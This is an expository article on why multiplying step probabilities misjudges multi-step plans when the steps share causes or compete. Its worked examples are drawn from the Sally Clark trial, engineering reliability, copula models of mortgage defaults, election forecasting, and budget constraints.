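# Estimating the success of multi-step plans when the steps share common causes

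## When step probabilities can be multiplied

When a plan or forecast requires several steps to succeed, people usually estimate its probability by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. For example, a product launch that needs a permit (80% likely) and a supplier (70% likely) gets a 56% chance. This calculation is correct if the steps are independent, meaning that learning how one step went would not change the estimate for the other. If a condition such as a recession changes the chances of several steps at once, the result will be too high or too low, sometimes by a large amount.

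A well-known example is the British trial of Sally Clark, a solicitor whom a jury at Chester Crown Court convicted in November 1999 of murdering her two baby sons, who had died about a year apart. The paediatrician Roy Meadow, a prosecution witness, agreed that the risk of one cot death (sudden infant death syndrome, or SIDS) in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543. He told the jury that the risk of two was that figure multiplied by itself, or about 1 in 73 million. In *Clark, R v*, the judgment on her second appeal, Lord Justice Kay (2003) quoted Meadow's comparison of this to backing an 80-to-1 outsider in the Grand National four years running and winning each time.

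Horse races are a fair model of independence because a different outsider runs each year, and last year's result is almost no help in predicting this year's. Two brothers share parents, genes and a home, so their deaths may not be independent. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) objected publicly that squaring the probability is valid only if SIDS cases arise independently within families. Nobody at the trial had offered evidence that they do, and unknown genetic or environmental factors could make a second case in a family much more likely. The society added that the error was probably large and all in one direction. Its president wrote in the Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) that the error went against the defendant.

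The two deaths can be dependent even if the first did not cause the second. The statistician Philip Dawid explained in *Statement of Professor A. P. Dawid*, which he wrote for the appeal, that learning that one baby died of SIDS makes it more likely that he had some predisposing factor, and therefore that his brother had it too. Dawid called independence an extreme assumption and an unreasonable one to start from, even for someone who lacks information.

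The 1 in 8,543 figure came from a government-funded study of infant deaths. Its text included a warning that the figures left out any family factors beyond the few in the table, but the jurors saw the table without the text. Britain ran a support programme for parents who had lost a baby to cot death and then had another baby. Kay wrote that if the 1 in 73 million figure were right, the whole programme was effectively wasted effort.

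The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in January 2003, mainly because the pathologist had not disclosed bacteriological results that pointed to a natural cause for the second death. The judges thought the statistics, if fully argued, would in all probability have been a separate ground for quashing them.

Dawid thought the squaring mattered less than another mistake, which was to treat the result as the probability that Clark was innocent. Even a correct figure for two SIDS deaths would not be that probability, because two murders in one family are also extremely rare and the two explanations have to be compared. To illustrate this, he squared the infant murder rate just as carelessly and got about 1 in 2.2 billion. This mistake is about how to use a joint probability, while the rest of this section is about how to calculate one.

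### The chain rule and the naive product

Three definitions explain Meadow's error. The marginal probability of a step, written P(A), is its chance with no assumption about how the other steps went. The conditional probability P(B | A), read "B given A", is the chance of B once A has happened. The joint probability P(A and B) is the chance that both happen. To get from the marginal probability of one death to the joint probability of two, Meadow needed a conditional probability, the risk to a second child in a family that has already lost one.

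The chain rule connects the three. For three steps it reads:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The chain rule always holds, however the steps are related, as long as the events conditioned on are possible. It works with the steps in any order and implies nothing about causes. For example, the chance of drawing four aces in a row from a shuffled pack without replacement is 4/52 × 3/51 × 2/50 × 1/49, or 1 in 270,725.

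The naive product drops the conditions and multiplies the marginal probabilities, P(A) × P(B) × P(C). Each of the four cards, considered alone, has a 1 in 13 chance of being an ace, so the naive product is 1 in 28,561. That is more than nine times the true probability, because each ace drawn leaves fewer for the next draw. In the Clark case, the dependence ran the other way, so the naive product was too low.

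Two steps A and B are independent when P(B | A) = P(B), and the naive product then gives the same result as the chain rule. A set of more than two steps is independent when no combination of outcomes changes the probability of any other step. Independence between every pair does not guarantee this. For example, suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and the three events are that the first coin lands heads, the second lands heads, and the two coins match. Each event has probability 1/2, and any two of them are independent. But if both coins land heads, they must match, so all three events happen together with probability 1/4, twice the 1/8 that the naive product gives.

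Step probabilities can be multiplied to get a plan's chance of success if each one is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose a planner believes that each of three steps has a 50% chance taken alone, but that the second has an 80% chance if the first succeeds, and the third a 90% chance if both do. The plan's chance of success is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 36%. Multiplying the three 50% estimates gives 12.5%, which is too low because it treats the steps as independent.

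One can estimate how far off Meadow was by putting a measured conditional risk into the chain rule. Glinge, Rossetti and colleagues used national registers to follow some 2.67 million infants in Denmark between 1978 and 2016 (*Risk of Sudden Infant Death Syndrome Among Siblings of Children Who Died*, 2023). Among 2,384 siblings of SIDS victims, eight also died of SIDS, which is 4.27 times the rate in the general population after adjustment for sex, age and calendar year (95% confidence interval 2.13 to 8.53). If the same factor applied to the Clarks, the chance of two deaths would be about 1 in 17 million instead of Meadow's 1 in 73 million, and the ends of the interval give roughly 1 in 34 million and 1 in 9 million. This estimate is rough because it rests on eight deaths and because the Danish ratio compares siblings with all infants, not with infants in homes that already look low-risk.

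Other estimates of the factor vary a good deal. Counsel assisting the Folbigg Inquiry, an Australian review of another mother's convictions, cited Ray Hill's estimate of five to ten times. Patient Care Online's *SIDS Recurrence Overestimated, Researchers Say* reported a review by Bacon and colleagues, who found increases of 1.7 to 10.1 times in earlier studies. They thought most of these figures were too high, but allowed that the risk to a second child may be slightly raised.

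The marginal probability was also uncertain. Using figures he admitted were speculative, Dawid estimated that the plausible SIDS rate in such families ranged from 0.04 to 0.32 per 1,000 births, compared with the quoted 0.117. A rate near the top of that range changes 1 in 73 million to about 1 in 9 million, even if the two deaths were independent. Squaring a probability also squares the factor by which it is wrong, so a threefold error becomes ninefold. Over six steps, the same threefold error at every step would produce a 729-fold error.

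### Plans that need everything, and systems that need one thing

Engineers know the naive product as Lusser's law, after the German engineer Robert Lusser. It concerns components in series, where the system works only if every component works, and it puts the reliability of the system at the product of the components' reliabilities:

R = r1 × r2 × … × rn

According to MacTutor's *A brief history of reliability*, Lusser derived the law as a consultant to the wartime V-1 missile programme, after the first ten missiles all failed despite careful attention to the quality of the parts. The story was reported after the war and may be too neat. The American Spectator's *Lusser's Law* places him in the mid-1950s as head of the reliability section at Redstone Arsenal, a rocket centre in Huntsville, Alabama.

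The law explains how reliable parts can make an unreliable missile. A hundred components that each work 99% of the time give a system that works 37% of the time. For the system to work 90% of the time, each component has to work about 99.9% of the time. The saying that a series system is weaker than its weakest link depends on independence. If every failure traced back to one cause, such as a bad batch of solder that ruins all hundred components or none, the system would work 99% of the time, as often as any one component.

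An all-needed plan succeeds only if every step does. The opposite is an any-suffices system, a set of backups that works as long as one of them does. Engineers say that its components are in parallel. If the components fail independently, the probability that the whole system fails is the product of their failure probabilities. For example, if two such pumps each fail 10% of the time, both fail 1% of the time, and at least one works the other 99%.

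Dependence affects the two structures in opposite ways. Take two components with success probabilities a and b. The chance that both fail is

P(both fail) = 1 − a − b + P(both succeed)

If a and b stay fixed, any increase in the chance that both steps succeed adds exactly the same amount to the chance that both fail. For example, if two components each work 90% of the time and are independent, both work 81% of the time, both fail 1% of the time, and exactly one works the remaining 18% of the time. If they always succeed or fail together, each still works 90% of the time, but both work 90% of the time and both fail 10% of the time. This raises the success rate of a plan that needs both components from 81% to 90% and lowers that of a system that needs only one from 99% to 90%.

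With three or more steps, a common cause that pushes them all the same way, such as a hidden condition that sets the odds for every step, makes both complete success and complete failure more likely than the naive product implies. Other kinds of dependence can raise the chance of complete success without raising the chance of complete failure. In the coin example, all three events happen together more often than the naive product implies, but they never all fail together, because two tails also count as a match.

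### The limits under any dependence

Often nobody knows how the steps depend on each other. The marginals still put limits on the joint probability, as Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, set out in a report for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. For n steps with probabilities p1 to pn, the chance that all of them succeed lies between

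max(0, p1 + p2 + … + pn − (n − 1)) and min(p1, p2, …, pn)

The probabilities of the individual steps set limits on the probability that all of them succeed. George Boole published at least part of this result in 1854, and Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that the limits cannot be tightened without information about how the steps depend on one another.

A plan cannot succeed more often than its least likely step, so that step's probability is the upper limit on the plan's chance of success. The plan fails if at least one step fails, and the chance of that is greatest when no two steps ever fail together. The plan's chance of failure is then the sum of the steps' failure probabilities, and the lower limit on its chance of success is 100% minus that sum. If the sum is 100% or more, the lower limit is zero.

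Suppose a plan has six steps, each with a 90% chance of success, and in a hundred attempts each step fails ten times. If the failures all occur in different attempts, sixty attempts fail and forty succeed. If they all occur in the same ten attempts, ninety succeed. If the steps are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives about 53 successes.

| Case | Independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
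|---|---|---|---|
| Six steps at 50% each, all succeed | 1.6% | 0% | 50% |
| Six steps at 90% each, all succeed | 53% | 40% | 90% |
| Three backups that each fail 10% of the time, all fail | 0.1% | 0% | 10% |
| Two events at 1 in 8,543 each, both happen | 1 in 73 million | 0 | 1 in 8,543 |

The naive product lies closer to the bottom of these ranges than to the top. The highest possible value is 1.7 times the product for six steps at 90%, 32 times for six steps at 50%, 100 times for the three backups, and 8,543 times for the Clark figures. Ignoring dependence can cause the largest relative errors when the events are individually unlikely or the list is long, which is also when multiplication produces the most striking numbers.

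Ferson and colleagues analyzed an engineering case where the limits make a practical difference. A pump fills a tank with compressed air, and a pressure switch stops the pump when the tank is full. If the switch sticks, a timer cuts the power after sixty seconds. The tank can rupture because it is defective, because one relay jams, or because the pressure switch and the emergency shutdown both fail. If failures are independent, the rupture risk is about 3.5 in 100,000 each time the system runs. Nearly all of that risk comes from the tank and the relay, since the switch and the shutdown very rarely fail together. When the analysts assumed nothing about how the switch and the shutdown parts depend on each other, the upper limit rose to 13.5 in 100,000, almost four times as high, and the double failure could be the largest risk in the system.

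Ferson and colleagues advise starting with no assumption about dependence and assuming independence only when the analyst can justify it. An obvious objection is that the resulting ranges, such as 0 to 50%, are often too wide to act on. The researchers accept that the ranges widen as the number of events grows, but reply that an analyst who wants a narrower answer should find evidence for it. Without that evidence, a single product looks precise only because the analyst assumed independence.

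Some of that evidence is easy to get. Components with the same vendor and repair history are unlikely to fail independently, and it is hard to see why the failure of one would make the others safer. An analyst who can justify only the direction of the dependence can still narrow the range. If earlier successes never make the next step less likely to succeed, the product of the step probabilities is the lower limit for a plan that needs every step. Six steps at 50% each then all succeed between 1.6% and 50% of the time. Likewise, if earlier failures never make the next failure less likely, the three backups all fail between 0.1% and 10% of the time. Multiplying therefore gives the most pessimistic figure for the plan and the most optimistic one for the backups.

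## One hidden condition behind many steps

To get a single figure instead of a range, a forecaster has to say why the steps of a plan tend to succeed together. Often they do because one condition that nobody can observe in advance, such as the state of the economy or the skill of the team, helps or harms them all.

For example, a business plan might need five steps that all depend on the economy, which has a 50% chance of being strong. Each step has a 90% chance of success in a strong economy and a 30% chance in a weak one, and the steps are independent once the state of the economy is known. The marginal probability of each step is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 60%. Naively multiplying the five marginal probabilities gives 7.8%.

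The correct method is to multiply within each state of the economy and then average the results. In a strong economy, all five steps succeed with probability 0.9^5, or 59%. In a weak one, the figure is 0.3^5, or 0.24%. The average is 29.6%, almost four times the naive product. With c standing for the possible conditions, the general formula is:

P(all n steps) = sum over c of P(c) × P(step 1 | c) × … × P(step n | c)

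The firm faces the same economy at every step, and nearly all of its 29.6% chance of completing all five steps comes from the case where that economy is strong. The naive product averages each step's probability across economies before multiplying, as if the firm faced a new economy at every step. The shared economy also makes all five steps fail together 8.4% of the time, compared with the 1.0% obtained by multiplying their average failure probabilities.

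The chain rule gives the same answer. Each success is evidence that the economy is strong, which raises the probability of the next step.

| Successes so far | Chance that the economy is strong | Chance of the next step | Chance of reaching and passing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 45% |
| 2 | 90% | 84% | 37.8% |
| 3 | 96% | 88% | 33.2% |
| 4 | 99% | 89% | 29.6% |

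If the first four steps have succeeded, the economy is almost certainly strong, so the fifth step's chance of success is close to 90%. A forecaster who enters 60% for every step is ignoring the evidence from the earlier successes.

The size of the correction depends on how much the condition changes each step's chance of success. If a strong economy raised that chance only to 65%, and a weak one lowered it only to 55%, each step's overall chance would still be 60%. The plan would then succeed 8.3% of the time, which is close to the result of multiplying the overall chances together.

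### A success rate that nobody knows

A hidden condition can also have many possible values. For example, a new team might attempt six similar tasks, with the same unknown chance p of completing each. If the tasks are independent once p is known, the chance of completing all six is the average of p^6 over the possible values of p.

This average is never lower than the naive product. Jensen's inequality states that if a function's graph curves upwards, the average of the function is at least the function of the average. The graph of p^n curves upwards between 0 and 1 whenever n is 2 or more, so:

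average of p^n ≥ (average of p)^n

The two sides are equal only if there is no uncertainty about p.

If every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely, its average is 50% and the naive product for six tasks is 1/64. The plan's actual chance of success is the average of p^6, which is 1/7, or about nine times as much. The chain rule gives the same answer. After k successes in a row, the chance of another is (k + 1)/(k + 2) by Laplace's rule of succession, so the plan's chance is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6 × 6/7, which simplifies to 1/7. Every number of successes from zero to six has this same probability, whereas with six fair coins, three heads would be the most common result, at 31%.

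Uncertainty about p has a large effect on the chance of six successes only if high values of p are plausible. If p is equally likely to be anywhere between 25% and 75%, the chance is 3.8%. If the range is 40% to 60%, the chance is 1.9%, close to the naive estimate of 1.6% from fixing p at 50%. Forecasters with any of these three views of p would give the same 50% estimate for a single task, so that estimate alone isn't enough to determine how likely six successes are.

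Evidence about the team narrows the gap between the naive product and the correct probability but doesn't close it. Suppose a forecaster starts by treating every value of p as equally likely, then sees the team complete nine of ten practice tasks. The average value of p rises to 83%, and the naive product for the next six tasks is 33%. The correct probability of completing all six is 40%, because the forecaster is still somewhat unsure how good the team is after ten tasks.

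### Causes, uncertainty and knock-on effects

The economy in the first example is a real-world cause. If the firm could try its plan in many different years, its successes would cluster in years when the economy was good.

The team's success rate may be fixed but unknown to the forecaster. If it is 80%, the team will complete all six tasks in about 26% of attempts, and its results on different tasks will be independent. The forecaster should still say 1 in 7 at the start, because each success would be a reason to expect the next. The results are dependent only for someone who doesn't know the rate.

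One step can also cause the next, as when a first contract pays for the factory that a second contract requires. This can produce exactly the same probabilities as a hidden condition, but the effects of intervening differ.

Suppose a sponsor guarantees the first of the firm's five steps. If the steps tend to succeed or fail together only because of the economy, the guarantee has no effect on the other four, and the plan's chance of success rises from 29.6% to 33.2%. If instead each success directly raises the chance of the next to the figures in the table, the plan's chance rises to 49.4%. The joint probability is enough for a forecast, but to decide which step to fund, the sponsor also has to know why the steps tend to succeed or fail together.

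### When the naive product is a lower limit

A condition that affects several steps can help some and hurt others. A strong economy may raise sales but make it harder to hire engineers. Sales might have a 90% chance of meeting their target in a strong economy and 30% in a weak one, with the chances reversed for hiring. If the two economies are equally likely, each step still has a marginal probability of 60%, but both succeed only 27% of the time, less than the naive 36% from multiplying the marginals.

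Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1967), in *Association of Random Variables, with Applications*, gave a condition that rules such cases out. They called a set of variables T = (T1, …, Tn) associated if

Cov[f(T), g(T)] ≥ 0

for every pair of functions f and g that never decrease when one of the variables increases. The covariance of two quantities is positive when they tend to be high together. The three mathematicians worked at Boeing's research laboratories, and their earlier report, *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application* (1966), had already connected the idea to the reliability of equipment.

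To apply this to a plan, we can score each step 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. We take f to be the first step's score and g to be the product of the other scores, which is 1 only if all those steps succeed. If the steps are associated, the chance that all of them succeed is at least the chance that the first succeeds multiplied by the chance that all the others do. Repeating the argument for the remaining steps shows that the naive product is a lower limit on the chance that the whole plan succeeds. The same reasoning applied to failures shows that the chance that every step fails is at least the product of the failure probabilities.

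Independent variables are always associated, and so are any quantities that never decrease when those variables increase. A forecaster can therefore list the independent factors that decide the steps, including the luck specific to each step, instead of checking every pair of functions. If increasing any of these factors never turns a step's success into failure, the naive product is a lower limit on the plan's chance of success.

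Checking that each pair of steps is independent is not enough, as the earlier example of two coin tosses showed. If the third event in that example is that the coins differ instead of match, any two of the events are still independent, but all three can't happen together, so the naive product is too high.

### The Gaussian copula and mortgage defaults

Financial firms have a standard version of the hidden-condition model, the one-factor Gaussian copula. A copula is a formula that combines marginal probabilities into joint ones. This one gives each step a score:

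score of step i = √ρ × V + √(1 − ρ) × e_i

V is a shared factor, and e_i is luck that affects only step i. V and all the e_i are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A step succeeds if its score passes a threshold, which the modeller sets to match that step's marginal probability of success. ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the scores of any two steps. When ρ is 0 the steps are independent, and when it is 1 V alone determines which steps succeed.

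With six steps at 50% each, a positive score means success. If ρ is 0.5, the shared factor and the separate luck have equal weight, so step i succeeds when e_i is greater than −V. All six succeed when −V is lower than every e_i. These seven values are independent draws from the same bell curve, so each is equally likely to be the lowest, and the chance that all six steps succeed is 1/7. This matches the result for an unknown success rate because, when ρ is 0.5, the chance of success for a given V is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1.

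Other values of ρ require numerical calculation. The chance that all six steps succeed is 1.6% when ρ is 0, which is the naive product. A weak shared factor, with ρ at 0.2, more than triples that chance to 5.5%. It rises to 14.3% when ρ is 0.5 and 27% when ρ is 0.8.

A shared factor also changes how quickly the chance of success falls as a plan gets longer. Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex of a simplex*, proved that for steps at 50%, the chance that all n succeed is roughly proportional to n^(1 − 1/ρ) when n is large. If ρ is 0.5, this is 1/n, so doubling the number of steps about halves the plan's chance. With independent steps, doubling the number of steps squares the chance, for example from 1 in 64 to 1 in 4,096.

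In finance, the events are usually defaults by borrowers. Palaisti (2026), in *Portfolio-Size Constraints on Default Correlation*, proved that if each borrower's chance of default stays fixed, a higher ρ makes it more likely that everyone defaults and more likely that nobody does. Palaisti also distinguished ρ, the correlation between hidden scores, from the correlation between the defaults themselves, which can be much smaller. For two loans that each have a 1% chance of default, a ρ of 0.5 gives a correlation of only about 0.12 between the defaults. Even so, both loans default about 0.13% of the time, about thirteen times as often as they would if the defaults were independent.

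Errors of this size matter greatly for collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO pools loans or bonds and divides the income into slices with different levels of risk. Owners of the safest slice lose money only if a large part of the pool defaults, so its value depends on how likely defaults are to happen together. According to MacKenzie and Spears's *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'* (2013), the mathematician Oldrich Vasicek developed the first Gaussian copula model in finance. David X. Li later brought in the idea of a copula from actuarial science, and investment banks and credit rating agencies used models of this family.

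The formula does not supply ρ, and an estimate based only on good years can be far too low. Suppose each of 100 mortgages has a 2% chance of default in a normal year and a 20% chance in a housing slump, and each year has a 10% chance of being a slump. Within a given year, the defaults are independent. There is about a 35% chance that ten years in a row are all normal. An analyst who studied only those ten years would correctly find a 2% default rate and no sign of dependence for those years.

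Suppose an investment loses money if ten or more of the mortgages default in a year. Using only data from normal years, the analyst would estimate the risk at about 1 in 29,000. The true risk is about 1 in 10, because a slump almost always causes ten or more defaults. More data from normal years would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong estimate. The dependence between defaults appears when the condition changes, so estimating it requires data from a slump or a judgment about what a slump would do.

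American mortgages before 2007 posed much the same problem, since house prices had been rising for years across most of the country. Salmon (2009) wrote in *Recipe for Disaster*, a magazine article about Li's formula, that people were making so much money with the formula that they largely ignored warnings about its limits. The formula then broke down when markets behaved in ways its users had not expected.

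A bad formula is only part of the explanation, however. MacKenzie and Spears drew on 114 interviews with people in the market and thought Salmon's account needed qualification. In a companion article, *'A device for being able to book P&L'* (2013), they found that modellers had not accepted the results uncritically and were sometimes highly critical of the copula. The way firms divided the work also mattered. In *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (2011), MacKenzie found that separate groups used different methods to evaluate mortgage-backed securities and CDOs, even though the two had similar structures. He connected this division to the problems with CDOs whose pools consisted of mortgage-backed securities.

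### Shared polling error in the 2016 election

Forecasters of American presidential elections face the same problem, because the winner is decided state by state and the polls in different states can be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a candidate has a 20% chance of an upset in each of three states and needs all three. The chance of winning all three is 0.8% if the states are independent, but about 5% under a Gaussian copula with a ρ of 0.5.

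In 2015 Nate Silver multiplied six stage probabilities to put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at about 2%. In November 2016 Trump won the presidency with upsets in Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. Silver's forecasting site, FiveThirtyEight, had given him a 29% chance, and other models tracked by The New York Times had given him 15%, 8%, 2% and less than 1%. The forecasters all had access to much the same polls, and all their models favoured Hillary Clinton. They disagreed mainly about how wrong the polls might be and whether the errors would run in the same direction.

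The Princeton Election Consortium, run by the neuroscientist Sam Wang, was among the most confident. Wang's (2016) *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?*, published two days before the vote, explained why his site gave Clinton a 98–99% chance. He first used state polls to estimate her chance in each of 56 contests, and combined these estimates as if their errors were independent. From the result, he calculated that all the polls would have to move 2.6 percentage points in the same direction to produce a tie.

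Wang then allowed for an error shared by every state, but he assumed that it was very small, typically less than one point. According to the same post, a typical error of 1.1 points would have lowered Clinton's chance to 95%, and one of about five points would have lowered it to FiveThirtyEight's level. Wang accepted that 1.1 points was more reasonable but did not want to change the official calculation so close to the election.

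By election day the lead had fallen to 2.2 points, and Wang (2016), in *Final Projections 2016*, gave Clinton 93% on the revised assumption. His method used a curve with fatter tails than the bell curve, a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. Applying that curve to the 2.2-point lead gives these results:

| Typical error shared by all states | Clinton's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 99% |
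| 1.1 points | 93% |
| 2 points | 82% |
| 4 points | 69% |

The day after the election, in *Looking ahead* (2016), Wang wrote that he had underestimated the shared error by a factor of five. He later decided to use a shared error of two points for the 2020 election. In *The New Gilded Age, By The Numbers*, he used that value to put Clinton's 2016 chance at 68%, lower than the 82% his 2016 curve gives.

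Wang expected a small error for two reasons, both similar to the analyst's reasoning about mortgages in normal years. His poll average had missed by an average of only 0.6 points in the previous six presidential elections, and he thought its movements during the campaign would reveal the error the states shared. But if pollsters fail to reach the same kind of voter throughout a campaign, their average can be steady and still wrong.

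FiveThirtyEight instead based its estimate on the accuracy of polling averages since 1972. Its simulations included errors that affected the whole country, a region or a demographic group. After the election, the site named correlated polling errors as the main reason it had given Trump a better chance than other models did. It also allowed for more uncertainty because about 12% of voters were undecided or supported other candidates, compared with 3% in 2012.

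A single result cannot show that 29% was the right figure. The pattern of polling errors is better evidence that the states were not independent. FiveThirtyEight found that Clinton fell short of her polls by four points in Michigan and Minnesota, five in Pennsylvania, and six in Iowa, Ohio and Wisconsin. The national polls missed by only about two points, partly because she beat her polls in California and several other safe states. FiveThirtyEight's model could produce this pattern because it included regional errors, not just one nationwide error. It had given Trump more than a 10% chance of winning the presidency while losing the popular vote. In a comment on the Princeton Election Consortium's *Politics & Polls #20*, Wang wrote that regional errors were worth thinking about but had not caused his mistake. The table supports him, since allowing for a larger nationwide error would have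 been enough to make his forecast much less confident.

A model can also include dependence in one place and omit it in another. The statistician Andrew Gelman and Kremp built an election forecast with correlated errors between states, then updated it with estimates from early voting. In *Election forecasting updating error* (2016), Gelman explained that they had treated the errors in those estimates as independent. The update therefore treated many estimates with the same flaw as strong, separate evidence, and wrongly pushed Clinton's chance of winning close to 100%.

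Checking a model's conditional probabilities can reveal such mistakes. Gelman did this with FiveThirtyEight's 2020 forecast and found that Trump won the election in only 60% of the simulations where he won California, one of the most Democratic states. A Trump victory there would almost certainly mean that he was winning nearly everywhere. In *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast* (2020), Gelman suggested that the site had added a separate error to each state and made large errors too likely. Trump could then win California in a simulation because of an error unrelated to the rest of the country.

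In 2024 the polls were nearly tied in seven battleground states, and Trump won all seven. If each state had been an independent coin toss, one candidate or the other would have won at least six of them 12.5% of the time. Silver, writing in the NZ Herald, had put the chance at about 60%, because even a small polling error in the same direction everywhere could decide most of the states.

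## Steps that compete or offset one another

The naive product is too low when a shared condition helps every step, but too high when success at one step makes success at the others less likely. This negative dependence often arises because the steps draw on the same limited supply of money, staff or time. For example, if the first step takes the best engineers, the later steps have to do without them.

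Some outcomes also exclude each other. Suppose three firms bid for one contract and each has a 20% chance of winning. A plan that needs two particular firms to win cannot succeed, although multiplying their chances gives 4%. The exclusion helps a supplier who has a deal with all three firms and needs only one to win. The supplier's chance is the sum of the three, 60%, compared with 49% if the firms were bidding for separate contracts with independent results.

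People can create negative dependence by relaxing after a success or taking more care after a failure. For example, a team might have a 60% chance of passing its first test. If it passes, it relaxes and has a 50% chance of passing the second. If it fails, it works harder and has a 75% chance. Its overall chance of passing the second test is therefore also 60%. Multiplying the two chances gives 36%, but the team passes both tests only 30% of the time. It fails both 10% of the time, compared with 16% if the tests were independent.

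### A fixed budget

Suppose a plan has five steps, but the firm can afford only three. It chooses the three at random, and a step succeeds only if the firm pays for it. Each step has a 60% chance of success, so the naive product is 7.8%, as in the earlier example of the shared economy. The plan's true chance of success was 29.6% in that example, but it is zero here because the firm never pays for more than three steps.

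The first term in the chain rule is 3/5, the chance that the first step gets money. If it does, the firm can pay for two of the other four, so the second step's chance is 2/4. If the second step is funded too, the third step's chance is 1/3, and if all three are funded, the fourth has no chance. A forecaster who looked only at the first two steps would see a modest error, since both succeed 30% of the time instead of the 36% expected if they were independent.

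The five steps also never all fail, although multiplying their failure probabilities gives a 1.0% chance that they do. If they were five alternative routes to the same goal, the firm would always complete three of them. A fixed budget therefore makes success less likely when the plan needs every step, but more likely when any one step is enough.

Money rarely decides a step's result completely. If steps with money succeeded 80% of the time and steps without it 30% of the time, each step's overall chance would still be 60%. With money for three of the five steps, all five would succeed 0.8^3 × 0.3^2, or 4.6%, of the time, a little over half the naive product of 0.6^5, or 7.8%.

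### Why many steps cannot all be strongly opposed

Correlation measures how strongly two steps tend to succeed or fail together. For two steps with the same marginal probability p, it is:

correlation = (P(both succeed) − p²) / (p × (1 − p))

The correlation between two steps is 1 if they always succeed or fail together and 0 if they are independent. In the fixed-budget example, it is (0.30 − 0.36)/0.24 = −0.25 for every pair. Five steps cannot all have a lower correlation with one another, so −0.25 may seem weak even though the steps compete directly for money.

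The reason is that the number of successes cannot vary by less than nothing. If n steps have the same marginal probability p and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the variance of the number of successes (its average squared distance from its mean) is:

n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The variance of the number of successful steps cannot be negative, so ρ cannot be lower than −1/(n − 1), which is −1/4 for five steps. With the fixed budget, exactly three steps succeed every time, so the variance is zero and ρ is at this limit.

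In 1937, Bruno de Finetti stated a limit on how negatively several variables can all be correlated with one another. *Geometric properties of multivariate correlation in de Finetti's approach to insurance theory* (Laurence, Wang and Barone, 2008) explains his geometric picture, in which each variable is an arrow and the correlation of two variables is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Two arrows can point in opposite directions, but a third cannot point directly away from both. With three arrows, the widest angle that every pair can share is 120 degrees, which gives a correlation of −1/2. As the number of arrows grows, that angle shrinks toward 90 degrees, or zero correlation. If the correlations differ between pairs, the same limit applies to their average.

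Likewise, if one step in a plan competes hard with two others, its failure helps both, so those two tend to succeed together.

Among three or more events, every pair can be as strongly opposed as the two events' individual probabilities allow only if no two of the events ever happen together, or no two ever fail together. This follows from a 1972 result by Dall'Aglio, which Lauzier, Lin and Wang (2023) restate in *Pairwise counter-monotonicity*. Either the success probabilities or the failure probabilities must then add up to at most 100%. Tickets in a lottery with one prize meet this condition, but five steps that each have a 60% chance of success do not, because their success probabilities add up to 300% and their failure probabilities to 200%.

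A long plan can be certain to fail even when its steps are only weakly correlated. Suppose a firm can afford only 99 of a plan's 100 steps, each step is equally likely to go unfunded, and every funded step succeeds. Each step then has a 99% chance of success, and multiplying these chances gives the plan a 37% chance. But the plan always fails because one step is always unfunded, even though the correlation between any two steps is only about −0.01.

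### An uncertain budget

Now suppose the firm does not know how much money it will have. It has a 20% chance of being able to pay for all five steps, a 40% chance of being able to pay for three and a 40% chance of being able to pay for two. It again chooses at random which steps to pay for. Each step's marginal probability is still 60%:

0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.6

The chance that any two particular steps both succeed is:

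0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.36

Any two steps both succeed with probability exactly 0.6 × 0.6, so every pair of steps is independent. Yet all five succeed together 20% of the time, more than twice the roughly 8% that multiplying their probabilities gives. A forecaster who checked all ten pairs would not detect this difference.

The steps compete for money when the budget is short, but the size of the budget is also a common cause, because a large budget helps every step. These two effects cancel out for any pair of steps, but not for the whole plan, which succeeds whenever the budget can cover every step.

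If each of five steps has a 60% chance of success and every pair is independent, the chance that all five succeed can be at most 20%, according to a formula in *Exact expressions for the maximal probability* (Berend, Ernst and colleagues, 2024). The lowest possible chance is zero. *The Maximal Probability that k-wise Independent Bits are All 1* (Peled, Yadin and Yehudayoff, 2008) notes that the minimum is zero for many combinations of probability and number of events. The table gives a budget that produces each result, along with two budgets that make every pair negatively correlated. In every row, each step has a 60% chance and the naive product is 7.8%.

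| Number of steps the firm can afford | Correlation of each pair | Chance that all five succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Always three | −0.25 | 0% |
| Two (20% likely), three (70%) or five (10%) | −0.125 | 10% |
| None (10% likely), three (60%) or four (30%) | 0 | 0% |
| Two (40% likely), three (40%) or five (20%) | 0 | 20% |

With the budget in the second row, every pair of steps competes, but the plan's probability of success is still higher than the naive product. A forecaster therefore cannot tell from pairwise correlations even whether the naive product is too high or too low. In this example, the forecaster would do better to estimate how likely the firm is to have enough money for all five steps.

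### Negative association

A stronger condition than negative correlation between pairs does make the naive product an upper limit. Joag-Dev and Proschan (1983), in *Negative Association of Random Variables with Applications*, called a set of variables negatively associated if

Cov[f(variables in group A), g(variables in group B)] ≤ 0

for every two groups A and B that have no variable in common, and every pair of functions f and g that never decrease when one of their variables increases. The groups must be separate because a variable always has a positive correlation with itself. The definition of positive association by Esary and colleagues has no such restriction.

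When the steps are negatively associated, the earlier argument for positive association works in reverse. The plan's chance of success is at most the naive product of the steps' success probabilities, and the chance that every step fails is at most the product of their failure probabilities.

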